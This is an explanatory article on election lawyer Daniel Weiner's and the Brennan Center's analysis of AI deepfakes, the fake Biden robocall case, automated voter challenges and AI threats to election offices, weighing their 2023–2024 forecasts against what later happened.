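# Daniel I. Weiner on AI, the 2024 U.S. Elections and Election Security

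## What Weiner warned of before the 2024 election

Daniel I. Weiner is an American election lawyer who directs the Elections and Government Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. In the year before the 2024 presidential election, he wrote and spoke about what artificial intelligence (AI) might do to American voting. He saw AI more as a means of worsening existing dangers than as a new one. These dangers included false information, efforts to keep people from voting, and attacks on the people who run elections.

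According to the Brennan Center's staff biography, Weiner earned a law degree at Harvard, practiced at Jenner & Block in Washington, and then was senior counsel to Ellen L. Weintraub, a member of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. His FEC experience shows in his work on AI, since most of the remedies he has backed come from the rules on political advertising. Chisun Lee, whom the Brennan Center now lists as its deputy executive director, has also held the title of program director.

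A few terms recur in that work. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is a convincing image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, of something nobody said or did. Manipulated media is a wider category that covers any image, audio or video altered to mislead, with or without AI. Voter suppression means efforts to stop eligible people from voting, whether by deception, intimidation or wrongly removing them from the rolls.

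Weiner set out his position most fully in *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena*, a policy brief of December 5, 2023, written with his colleague Lawrence Norden. Weiner and Norden counted at least four bills in Congress on deepfakes and similar content in federal elections and at least four more on such content in general. California, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had already passed their own laws. Ron DeSantis's campaign had released AI-generated images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the public health official whom many Republican primary voters disliked. A day after the brief appeared, the election-law scholar Rick Hasen (2023) wrote in a blog post of the same title that it echoed many of the recommendations in his book *Cheap Speech*.

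### The threat-amplifier claim

Weiner and Norden conclude that deepfakes are "less a freestanding threat than a threat amplifier." They point out that deceptive ads, voter suppression, attacks on election workers and campaigns to discredit results all predate deepfakes and would continue if all AI-generated content disappeared. Weiner used the same phrase with reporters, including in a February 2024 NPR story that Michigan Public ran as *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble*.

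Weiner's claim that AI amplifies existing election threats can be tested. If he is right, AI-related trouble in an election should mostly take familiar forms and come from people with familiar motives. AI should also make their tricks cheaper, faster or more convincing, and therefore more damaging. A harm with no earlier counterpart would count against the claim, as would a run of AI fakes that deceived no more people than crude edits would have.

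Weiner put no number on how much AI would amplify existing threats, either in the brief or in his interviews. His description fits a technology that makes voter deception slightly more effective as well as one that makes it ten times more effective, and the two would justify very different laws. The brief also gives examples of deception that didn't need AI. Opponents darkened Barack Obama's skin in attack ads. In 2020, a Trump ad altered three photographs to show Joe Biden alone and hiding, and Biden's campaign spliced video so that Trump seemed to call the coronavirus a hoax. A doctored video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, apparently drunk and slurring her words, went viral. These examples support the view that the threat is old, but they also raise the question of how much AI adds when the old tools work so well.

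In a November 2023 paper on a related subject, Weiner and Mekela Panditharatne, a Brennan Center lawyer, argue that generative AI makes an existing kind of fraud, fake public comments, harder to detect. In 2017, bots sent the Federal Communications Commission more than a million comments from invented citizens who wanted to repeal net neutrality, the rules that require internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Regulators caught the scheme because hundreds of thousands of the comments were suspiciously similar, but generative AI can word every comment differently. Panditharatne and Weiner also cite a 2020 field experiment in which researchers sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. People wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, then a leading language model, wrote the other half. On three issues, legislators answered both kinds at statistically indistinguishable rates.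 On three others, they answered the AI-written emails only 2 percent less often on average. The experiment measured replies, not whether the emails changed legislators' views or votes.

Weiner worried about how little money and skill election deepfakes required, and how little time there might be to respond to them. The brief mentions a professor who made a deepfake of himself in eight minutes for $11. In a 2024 FiveThirtyEight article, published by Good Morning America as *States are cracking down on deepfakes ahead of the 2024 election*, Weiner said that people without much money or technical ability could now make reasonably convincing fakes. He added that some of the risks AI worsens, such as disinformation, had grown since 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. The NPR interview, which took place a few weeks after a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats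 to skip their primary, was about timing. A fake that appears just before a vote leaves journalists and campaigns little chance to check it and respond.

### The Slovak recordings

Weiner illustrated the danger of timing with an example from Slovakia. In the days before the country's 2023 parliamentary election, fake audio recordings went viral in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk about rigging the vote and doubling the price of beer. His party narrowly lost to one led by a pro-Russian politician. In the brief, Weiner and Norden reported only that some commenters had speculated about an effect on the final vote. Two months later Weiner went further, telling NPR that "there is a plausible case that that really did impact the outcome."

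His reasons were that the stakes were high and that the fake came at a critical moment. These are reasons to think an effect possible, but they do not separate the effect of the recordings from everything else that moved Slovak voters in the last week of the campaign. To show that the audio decided the result, one would need to know how many people heard it, how many of those believed it, and how many then switched parties or stayed home, and compare that number with the margin. Weiner offered no such estimate, so his remark is best read literally, as a plausible case rather than a finding.

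A deepfake can lose a candidate votes without changing who wins, and a later Irish example shows why that distinction matters. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that the vote was off and that she was withdrawing, and it urged her supporters not to vote. She won, but *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that Vijay Rangarajan, the head of Britain's Electoral Commission, still said a similar video in a British election would move a significant number of votes. Connolly's victory doesn't prove that the video had no effect, just as Šimečka's defeat doesn't prove that the audio worked.

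The Slovak case shows at least that someone could make fake audio good enough to go viral and release it when there was hardly time to rebut it. The clips circulated on Facebook, but the manipulated media policy of its owner, Meta, covered only video. Weiner and Norden concluded from that gap that rules on fakes should cover audio and still images as well as video, which holds whatever effect the recordings had on the result.

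### Labels first, bans for a few cases

The brief takes lawmakers through four questions: why regulate, what conduct to cover, how to regulate it, and whom to hold responsible. The order matters because the reason for regulating limits the answers to the other three questions. Under the First Amendment, a legislature generally cannot prohibit a lie simply because it is a lie. Weiner told NPR that no truth-in-advertising rule exists for political ads, and that a law therefore has to fit a problem the government has identified.

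Weiner and Norden think two aims are strong enough to justify new rules. One is an informed electorate. The Supreme Court recognized this interest in *Buckley v. Valeo*, its 1976 campaign finance decision, and it already justifies making advertisers disclose who paid for an ad. The other is protecting the integrity of the election itself from lies about where, when and how to vote, and from fabricated evidence of fraud, which they fear could feed the kind of conspiracy theory that led to the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. They are more hesitant about special rules to shield candidates and election workers, partly because libel and defamation law already gives victims a remedy. They are even more doubtful about policing political discourse in general, because the line between disinformation and a misguided opinion is often unclear.

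They would cover convincing images, recordings or videos that show an event or statement that never happened, whether or not AI was used. They would start with paid campaign ads, and they suggest as a model the federal rules on "electioneering communications," which apply to broadcast, cable and satellite ads that name or show a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. They would extend that model to the internet and exempt journalism, parody and satire. Edits that only change how someone looks would probably stay legal, because a ban on them would be harder to defend in court. By that standard, the rules would not cover the ads that darkened Obama's skin. That is awkward because the brief itself uses those ads as an example, but it allows for a rule that a judge can apply.

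Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, a policy research organization, told FiveThirtyEight that legislators had perhaps "over-calibrated" on fakes of candidates. He and other experts had given state election chiefs six scenarios of AI-related harm, including fake local news sites and cloned voices of local election officials. None involved an impersonated politician. His criticism applies to many of the state bills of the time. It applies less to Weiner and Norden, who wanted to ban fakes that mimic election officials to mislead voters, regardless of who makes them or whether anyone is paid.

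On the third question, how to regulate, Weiner prefers labels. Courts usually judge disclosure rules more leniently than bans because a label lets the speaker go on speaking, and voters of different politics tend to like labels. Weiner and Norden acknowledge that viewers miss disclaimers, that people can edit them out, and that platforms sell finely targeted ads that hardly any human reviews. Disclosure was also weak in Slovakia, where some of the other fake recordings did say that AI had made them, but only 15 seconds into 20-second clips. At least one researcher considered the delay a deliberate trick.

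Because labels fail in these ways, Weiner and Norden accept outright bans on two kinds of content that they think have almost no value as speech. These are material meant to keep people from voting by misleading them about the process, and fake footage or audio of crimes, such as ballot fraud, made to discredit a result. They also see a strong case for banning at least some other deepfakes, such as those of a candidate spread by opponents. They say broader bans might also survive in court, but should probably apply only in a set period before an election, as in Texas (30 days) and Minnesota (90 days), with clear exceptions for parody.

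They would place responsibility mainly on candidates, political action committees and others who make or spread the fakes. Laws that cover ordinary people posting their political views are the most likely to be challenged. Large platforms would have the lighter duties of keeping a public file of political ads that records whether each one uses a deepfake, and taking reasonable steps to make sure the required labels appear.

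Weiner kept to this order after the election. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025), a February report which Weiner co-wrote, found that the worst had not happened in 2024. It again put labels first, with "targeted prohibitions" for especially harmful content. It now specifies one such ban, on knowingly spreading, within 60 days of an election, a deepfake with strong potential to suppress votes, such as one that shows an inaccessible polling place or officials turning voters away. The report also proposes strengthening deceptive practices laws, which forbid knowingly spreading falsehoods about when, where or how to vote in order to keep people from voting. These laws would expressly cover AI systems and apply to developers who deliberately design tools to disenfranchise people. The 2023 brief had covered only those who make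 or spread fakes and the platforms that carry them.

Most states have also chosen labels. By June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Twenty-eight of them require disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even when they carry a warning. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports that courts have struck down California's and Hawaii's laws on First Amendment grounds. These rulings bear out Weiner's caution about free speech. They are weaker evidence that labels are the safe choice, since a disclosure rule can also be too broad.

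Weiner mostly argues that labels are lawful, but lawful labels may not protect anyone, and his critics have a point here. Perault and Brennen (2023), in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, published six days after the brief, saw little evidence that watermarks and disclaimers would deal with the harms of synthetic political ads. They wanted lawmakers to target electoral harms rather than the technology.

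Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, make a related objection to the state laws. A narrow definition of AI lets a bad actor tell the same lie with a different tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. Weiner and Norden avoid much of this problem because their labels would apply to manipulated media of any origin. Their approach is also more consistent than an AI-only law with the claim that AI amplifies existing threats, since those threats call for rules that apply even when no AI is used. On lies meant to keep people from voting, Weiner's position is close to that of these critics, because he too would punish the deception itself.

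## The fake Biden robocall and AI-assisted voter suppression

Less than seven weeks after Weiner and Norden published their brief, a case in New Hampshire began to test how well existing law punishes that kind of deception. On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice called Republican efforts to attract Democratic voters "a bunch of malarkey," a favorite Biden phrase, and told listeners to "save your vote for the November election," although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

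The primary was unusual, which later mattered in court. Ramer (2025) explains in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the Democratic National Committee, at Biden's request, had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar. Biden kept his name off the ballot but won as a write-in candidate.

### Making and tracing the call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a Democrat challenging Biden for the nomination, but New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) notes that the Phillips campaign denied any part in the scheme.

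The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, reconstructed Kramer's actions that weekend from emails, texts and an interview. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he wrote the script and emailed it at 8:57 on Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician familiar with AI tools. The magician used voice software from Eleven Labs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The often-repeated figures of $1 and less than 20 minutes, which appear in the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), cover only producing the audio, not the magician's fee or the cost of the calls.

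Kramer gave the recording to Voice Broadcasting, a calling firm, with a list of likely Democratic voters. He told the firm to display the phone number of a former state party chair who was helping to run the write-in campaign for Biden. By 7:12 on Sunday evening the firm had placed 9,581 calls. Many may have gone to answering machines, and Kramer told investigators he had targeted about 5,000 registered Democrats, so the number of people who listened may have been lower.

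Kramer also told the magician that nobody could trace the call because the number was fake, but an industry group that follows suspicious calls back through the network identified Lingo Telecom as the carrier where some of the calls had started. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. By February 6 the FCC had sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter. The public learned Kramer's name only on February 23, when the magician went to the press, and Kramer admitted his role three days later.

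Kramer has since said he wanted to warn the country about AI. At trial he called it "my one good deed this year." If he was telling the truth, the best-known American case of AI voter suppression was a stunt meant to draw attention to AI, and it is weaker evidence of what ordinary operatives will do with the technology. But he kept quiet for weeks, and the magician said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails, which is strange behavior for someone trying to raise an alarm. The FCC concluded that he meant to deprive people of their votes.

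It is unknown whether he succeeded. The FCC did not estimate the effect on turnout in its order, and it didn't need to, because the law it applied punishes the intent to defraud or harm even if the fraud fails. The three voters who later sued Kramer all recognized the fake and voted. If one call in a hundred had kept a voter home, about 96 fewer people would have voted in the primary.

### Penalties, an acquittal and a default

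The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act already limited calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice," and on February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled that those words cover AI-generated voices. Kramer's message was a recording, so the law arguably covered it even without the ruling. The ruling matters more for AI systems that talk to people live.

Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the FCC penalized Kramer and Lingo without accusing either of breaking the robocall law. The agency fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 for using a false phone number. It checked a sample of 3,000 calls and charged $1,000 for each, then doubled the total because the conduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful. The act would not have applied if Kramer had used the cloned voice with his own number.

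Lingo got in trouble for vouching for the number. Carriers sign each call with a grade that shows other carriers how far to trust the caller ID. The top grade, A, means that the signer knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. The FCC's *Order* (2024) settling the case records that Lingo gave an A to 3,978 of the calls. It had relied on a certification from Life, a customer for 16 years, and did nothing more to check the number. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed, and to tighten its checks.

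Kramer has refused to pay his $6 million fine, and he may never have to. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that FCC fines are not binding until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, at which the agency's findings carry no weight. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) adds that the department has five years from the date of an order to sue, so it has until September 2029 to sue Kramer.

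In June 2025 a jury in Belknap County acquitted Kramer of all charges, which included 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. They also said that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Ramer writes that jurors "apparently agreed," though juries don't give reasons for an acquittal.

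Kramer lost the civil suit, but only because he never appeared. The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters sued him and the three companies under the Voting Rights Act, the robocall law and two state election laws. The companies settled, and Life and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged in a consent judgment, posted by the League of Women Voters (2025), that the call could intimidate voters. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found Kramer liable on all four counts and proposed $7,500 for each of the three voters. The magistrate judge explained that his acquittal did not matter because the civil claims rest on different statutes and need less proof. Nobody objected, and District Judge McAuliffe approved the recommendation that November in *Order* (2025). Kramer told Insurance Journal (2025) that he won't pay that money either.

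The result is a weak precedent, though the League of Women Voters describes it as a critical one. When a defendant defaults, the court takes the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so nobody tested them at trial. The court also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens may sue under the section of the Voting Rights Act that forbids intimidating voters, a point on which other courts disagree. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation's *Response in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Objections to the Magistrate Judge's Report* (2024) argued that Congress wrote that section to stop racist political violence, and that the plaintiffs were turning it against political expression. A call that misleads people about their vote is very different from a threat of violence, and a defendant who appeared in court might have used that difference in their defense.

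Existing law was enough to trace the call within weeks and to get money or promises from the companies that carried it. According to the public record, Kramer has not yet paid any fines or damages. A lack of rules about AI doesn't explain that. His lawyers' arguments to the jury concerned what counts as an election and who counts as a candidate, and they would work just as well against a deepfake statute that used the same terms. The case also complicates Weiner and Norden's focus on the people behind the fakes, since the companies that carried the call turned out to be much easier to hold to account than Kramer was.

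### What the Brennan Center expected next

The Brennan Center published its brief on AI and voter suppression in April 2024, while these cases were still pending. Its forecasts are best attributed to the institution rather than to Weiner, though the argument resembles his. The brief compares the Biden call to older tricks, such as the robocalls that told Texans on the day of their 2020 primary that voting would take place the next day.

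In its brief, the Brennan Center described several worst cases for November. People might fake audio or video of emergencies at polling places, damaged voting machines and drop boxes, or officials turning voters away. They might set up chatbots to spread falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or copy election websites in bulk. The Center conceded that AI would not "magically" overcome partisanship or access to reliable information. It worried mainly about scale, since a small effect on each person can add up across millions of people.

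Weiner and his co-authors later found that the worst cases did not happen. Foreign operatives circulated fake videos about voting, the closest match to the staged emergencies. Chatbots gave people wrong ballot deadlines, but by mistake, whereas the brief's scenario involved chatbots built to deceive. The prediction that has proved most accurate is that others would copy the Biden call's basic method of using a trusted politician's face or voice to tell supporters not to vote. The fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly in Ireland in 2025 used this method.

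The scale argument is harder to judge because testing it would require a campaign that reaches millions, and the Biden call reached a few thousand phones.

### EagleAI and mass voter challenges

The brief's other forecast concerned mass voter challenges. Most states let private citizens challenge another person's registration, and in a mass challenge they dispute many registrations at once. Before the 2022 election, a handful of activists in Georgia challenged close to 100,000 registrations, using little more than the postal service's change-of-address list, tax records and online maps. In one Georgia county, one organization challenged the registrations of more than 6 percent of all registered voters, and officials had to check tens of thousands of names shortly before an election.

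The EagleAI software automates this work by comparing names and addresses on the voter roll with other data, including obituaries from funeral home websites, prison and health department records, business addresses and land-use codes. If a match suggests that a voter has died, moved or registered at a place where nobody lives, the user can prepare a challenge form in a few clicks. According to one demonstration, the software stores finished forms so that activists can file them on the last permitted day, when officials have the least time to review them. Its makers advertise "multi-tiered algorithms" and "the use of AI," but the Brennan Center calls it only "seemingly" AI-driven. It may be closer to ordinary database matching than to the systems behind deepfakes.

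Matching of this kind goes wrong for ordinary reasons, such as two people sharing a name, a clerk swapping two digits, an outdated list, or someone renting a room in a building the county has coded as commercial. A match shows that two records are similar, but it doesn't show that they describe the same person or that the person has lost the right to vote.

Even a low error rate produces many bad challenges, because nearly everyone on a voter roll belongs there. In a hypothetical county with 500,000 registrations, 1 percent, or 5,000, might be out of date. If the software found all 5,000 and wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the rest, it would also flag 4,950 eligible voters, about half of everyone flagged. The output wouldn't show which registrations were out of date, so someone would have to check each case by hand, and voters might have to respond quickly to stay on the roll.

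The brief reported in April 2024 that activist groups were already using EagleAI to file challenges and that at least one Georgia county had approved it for maintaining its own rolls. The county's decision worried the Brennan Center because officials might judge challenges with the same flawed tool that had produced them. Panditharatne and colleagues later wrote that activists had used AI systems to support voter suppression during the election, but their overview gives no figures. This evidence establishes that the tool was used, but not that it caused harm. Checking whether the forecast came true would require the number of challenges people filed with the software, the number officials upheld, and the number of removed voters who were eligible.

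This case also illustrates Weiner's description of AI as a threat amplifier. The motive, the legal procedure and the bad data all existed in 2022. The software adds speed, and perhaps an air of authority. The useful safeguards are therefore ones that apply to any mass challenge. The April brief recommended that states require challengers to have firsthand knowledge of the voter's situation, which would rule out challenges based on any database match. It also recommended that a human review every AI-assisted removal from the rolls. The 2025 report proposes adding audits of systems that officials use to identify ineligible voters.

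### The remedies and what became of them

The February 2025 report that Weiner co-wrote recommends countering voter suppression with the broader deceptive practices laws and 60-day deepfake ban described earlier, and with tighter robocall rules.

The April brief had already addressed a technical problem with the first of these. Someone who builds a chatbot to mislead voters may never see the particular falsehoods it produces, and so could escape a law that requires knowing a claim is false. The Brennan Center proposed that the law require only that the developer knew the tool's purpose was to produce false claims. Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia already had laws against lying about voting procedures. The federal version, the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, was still a bill, and in 2025 Weiner and his co-authors were still asking Congress to strengthen "laws and bills"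 of this type.

Kramer's script shows a limit of this approach. The FCC treated "save your vote" as a false statement that people could not vote in both elections, but a defense lawyer could call it bad advice, which is legal. The proposed deepfake ban would fit his case better because it would apply to the fake itself, however a jury reads one ambiguous phrase. Its drafters would still have to make clear that an unsanctioned primary counts as an election.

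When the April brief came out, many state deepfake laws and bills dealt with fakes that damage candidates, so a state can have a deepfake law and still lack the ban that Weiner's report recommends.

The report recommends that Congress close a gap in the robocall rules for landlines. Political robocalls to cellphones need the owner's prior consent, but under certain conditions callers may ring landlines without it, even with a cloned voice. People over 65 are more likely than others to have a landline. The New Hampshire court did find Kramer liable for calls to residential lines, but he wasn't in court to claim an exemption. The report also recommends that the FCC finish a proceeding, begun in August 2024, to strengthen the consent rules for AI calls. The agency's chair at the time, Jessica Rosenworcel, wanted callers to disclose an AI voice at the start of a call. Ramer reported that after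 Donald Trump won the presidency, the agency showed signs of moving toward looser regulation.

In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political robocalls, including those with AI voices, reach cellphones without prior consent. Its president said that political speech deserved the same treatment as calls about package deliveries and doctor's appointments. In a National Consumer Law Center appeal, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) warned of deepfakes that mimic recognizable voices. The FCC took public comments, and in early October KSHB's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported that the request was under consideration. But later that month, Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) cited a Reuters report in which an FCC spokesperson said there were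 "zero plans" to act on it.

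## Threats to election officials and election systems

The Brennan Center also expected AI to help people attack the offices that run elections. It gave its fullest early warning in *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security*, a brief published on October 5, 2023, two months before Weiner and Norden's brief on deepfakes. Weiner's colleagues wrote the October brief, but the February 2025 report he co-wrote repeats most of its forecasts.

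### What the October 2023 brief expected

The first worry was phishing, which means sending messages that seem to come from a trusted source to steal a password or plant harmful software. Days before the 2016 election, Russian military intelligence sent infected emails to 122 local election officials from addresses that looked like a vendor's. The FBI later confirmed that the hackers had breached two county election departments, though there is no sign that they affected the count. Language models let attackers write such emails faster and without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away. An attacker can also use a cloned voice to pose as a supervisor when phoning an election worker.

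AI could also make harmful software more effective. The Brennan Center's example was BlackMamba, a demonstration program that uses AI to write itself new code every time it runs and uses ChatGPT to pick out keystrokes worth stealing, such as passwords. Some experts the Center interviewed did not think BlackMamba itself posed much danger to elections. AI also helps defenders, for instance by filtering out phishing emails, and Jeremy Epstein of the National Science Foundation called the net outcome "wildly uncertain."

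The Center worried more about AI being used to impersonate election offices and officials. Generative AI can copy election websites and fake a video of an official from a few minutes of footage. A senator can rebut a fake within hours, but many of the country's nearly 10,000 local election officials have no press staff. Only one in four election offices used a .gov web address, which is restricted to verified government bodies.

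The Center also expected a flood of public records requests. Since 2020, activists looking for proof of fraud had sent the same request to many offices at once. A state can draft one answer to identical requests, but AI can vary the wording, as it can with fake public comments. Norden (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to senators, added that offices could also face mass phone calls that each seem to come from a different person. The offices that would handle these requests and calls also have to check mass voter challenges.

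The Center acknowledged that most of these dangers were old. Its experts thought election offices could counter AI-related cyber risks in 2024 with measures they had recommended for years, such as paper ballots, audits and a second proof of identity at login. Staffing was the weak point, since nearly half of the offices had at most one full-time employee. David Triplett, the elections manager in Ramsey County, Minnesota, wondered whether talk about AI's power was making people more suspicious of elections.

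In the December brief, Weiner and Norden wrote that election workers already faced threats and violence stirred up by the election denial movement, and that deepfakes could make this worse. They cited the Georgia poll workers whom Rudy Giuliani, a lawyer for Trump, defamed after the 2020 election. Candidates give up some protection of their reputation when they run for office, but many election workers are not public figures and have not made that choice. Still, they feared that a blanket ban on such deepfakes would deter legitimate criticism of officials, and thought it could often make more sense to update defamation and similar laws.

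### A rehearsal in Arizona

*How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day exercise in December 2023 in which the office of Arizona's secretary of state tested several of these attacks on the people who would have to deal with them. Participants came from 14 of the state's 15 counties. The organizers used AI-written emails and texts, supposedly from the state's election security office, to try to get participants' login details. They also used a fake recording of a state official telling participants to keep polling places open because of a nonexistent court order. All the tools they used were free or cheap.

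By the second day, many participants were asking callers for credentials and confirming instructions in group chats. That is encouraging, but the exercise did not test how well training works against AI phishing. Each team had a limited budget for defences, and if it bought anti-phishing training, the organizers removed the phishing scenario.

### What happened in 2024

The AI-assisted attacks on election infrastructure that the Brennan Center had feared did not happen. At the time, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, ran a federally funded network through which election offices shared reports of attacks. According to CIS's *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up* (2024), members reported no successful break-ins. They mostly saw password guessing and scans for network weaknesses, much as in 2020. Phishing made up 6 percent of Election Day reports, down from 10 percent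 in 2020. CIS linked none of this to AI.

The phishing figures are weak evidence on their own. They are shares of all reports, so the number of phishing emails could have grown while the share fell. Officials also report only the phishing emails they notice, and well-written ones are hard to spot.

The lack of any known break-in is stronger evidence, and other findings support it. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, reported on a classified assessment that found influence campaigns by Russia, Iran and China but no successful interference. After the 2020 and 2022 elections, intelligence agencies had concluded that foreign governments were choosing influence campaigns over the hard work of hacking election systems because they thought the campaigns worked better. If that was still true in 2024, better hacking tools would have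 made little difference, because the most capable attackers were not trying to break into election systems.

The worst disruption on Election Day came from emailed bomb threats. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Despite bomb threats and disinformation, a fairly smooth election* (2024) reported 32 in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes Atlanta, and threats in six other states. Officials evacuated some polling places, and courts extended voting hours. Police found no explosives. Threats made up 14 percent of the Election Day reports the Center for Internet Security received, up from 2 percent in 2020. Georgia's secretary of state blamed Russia, and some emails came from Russian addresses, but in December the Center for Internet Security still considered it unclear who had sent them.

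There is no sign that AI played a part in the threats. A second wave of emails, on November 8 and 9, used nearly identical wording, which a language model could easily have varied. Cait Conley, who oversaw election security at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told reporters that officials had often rehearsed for bomb threats (Michigan Public, 2024).

### Threats and harassment in the surveys

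The Brennan Center surveys local election officials every year. In early 2024, 38 percent of the 735 officials surveyed said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse. The share was the same among 858 officials in spring 2025, then fell to 32 percent among 834 officials in January and February 2026 (*Local Election Officials Survey*, 2026).

Each survey has a margin of error of 3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the six-point drop. But fewer than one in ten officials invited in 2026 responded, and the margin doesn't account for differences between officials who answered and those who didn't. The Center later reweighted its 2024 data to correct an error, so comparisons with the figure it first published are less certain.

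These totals do not separate abuse that involved AI from abuse that didn't. The Brennan Center reported that 14 percent of officials surveyed in 2026 reported threats, and 65 percent of those had received one in person, most often at the office. AI adds little to threats made in person. In the same survey, 63 percent worried that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, but that figure measures fear rather than incidents. The surveys support Weiner and Norden's premise that election workers already had a serious problem, but not the prediction that deepfakes would make it worse, since reported abuse fell while the tools improved.

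### The records requests that came

The flood of records requests did arrive, but mostly from businesses. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) describes startups that collect government records and use AI to turn them into sales leads. Two companies each send about 180,000 requests a year. University of Florida researcher David Cuillier concluded that AI wrote all or part of at least 29 percent of the requests that the federal Department of Education received in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025. Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026) reports that Chautauqua County, New York, needed another paralegal to keep up, at a cost of $105,982.

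The Brennan Center was therefore right that AI would make requests easy to produce, but it had expected people to use them to disrupt elections. This difference affects which remedies would work. The February 2025 report proposes better captchas, the tests that websites use to tell people from bots, and Norden wanted agencies to be free to ignore requests sent through fraudulent use of bots. Neither measure would stop a company that files openly under its own name. In a 2024 survey described in *Unduly Burdensome Public Records Requests and their Effects on Local Election Officials*, election officials reported a growing burden but preferred openness and better technology to punishing requesters.

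### The defences Weiner and his co-authors proposed

In the security chapter of the 2025 report, Panditharatne and colleagues mostly call for more funding. Congress provided $805 million for election security over one four-year period, but states received only about $200 million in the four years before the 2024 election. Most local election offices still had little or no cybersecurity expertise of their own.

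Their cheapest proposal is to copy Illinois, which spends around $1.1 million a year on 10 state cybersecurity experts who help local officials in 102 counties find and fix weaknesses. At least six other states have similar programs. Providing the same level of help nationwide would cost about $34 million a year. Four years of it would cost less than the states received from Washington even during the period of low federal funding. Replacing outdated voting equipment would cost more than $200 million, and a national campaign to teach voters about AI would cost $126 million.

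Weiner and his co-authors also want federal security standards for the companies that sell election systems, and digital signatures that let people check whether a document or video came from an election office. Signatures can prove that a real video is real, but a voter who sees a fake on social media has to know that a signature should be there. Because Weiner and his co-authors see AI as amplifying existing threats, most of their other proposals would be worth paying for even if generative AI did not exist.

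### Federal cuts

The report called for more support for CISA, which had led thousands of security assessments and trainings in election offices before the 2024 vote. A month later the agency halted its election security work, Shorman reported in *Local election officials worry about federal cuts to security, survey shows*. The Department of Homeland Security also stopped paying for the network that had collected the 2024 incident reports. Norden (2026) said in a June statement that the loss of the Foreign Influence Task Force had left states unable to see what foreign adversaries were doing.

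In the 2025 survey, 61 percent of officials were concerned about the cuts at CISA, and 80 percent wanted it to offer at least as much support as in 2024, according to Axios' *Local election officials start looking to states after Trump cuts* (2025). A year later, 75 percent said their state or local government had given them no additional resources to make up for federal cuts. That figure doesn't measure how much protection they lost, because an office that had never used CISA's services could give the same answer. In April 2023, only 29 percent of local officials knew about the agency's scans for weaknesses.

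CISA published an election security plan in September 2026, but officials told reporters it came too late, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan* (2026). The agency ran a war room on Election Day in 2024. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that CISA would be largely absent for the 2026 midterms.

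### A difference of degree

While this support was shrinking, AI became much better at finding flaws in software. Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model could do this better than expert security researchers, and initially offered it only to selected technology firms and infrastructure operators. Derek Tisler, a lawyer in the program Weiner directs, responded in *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks*, an article republished by The Fulcrum. He argued that such models change the degree of the threat but not its kind.

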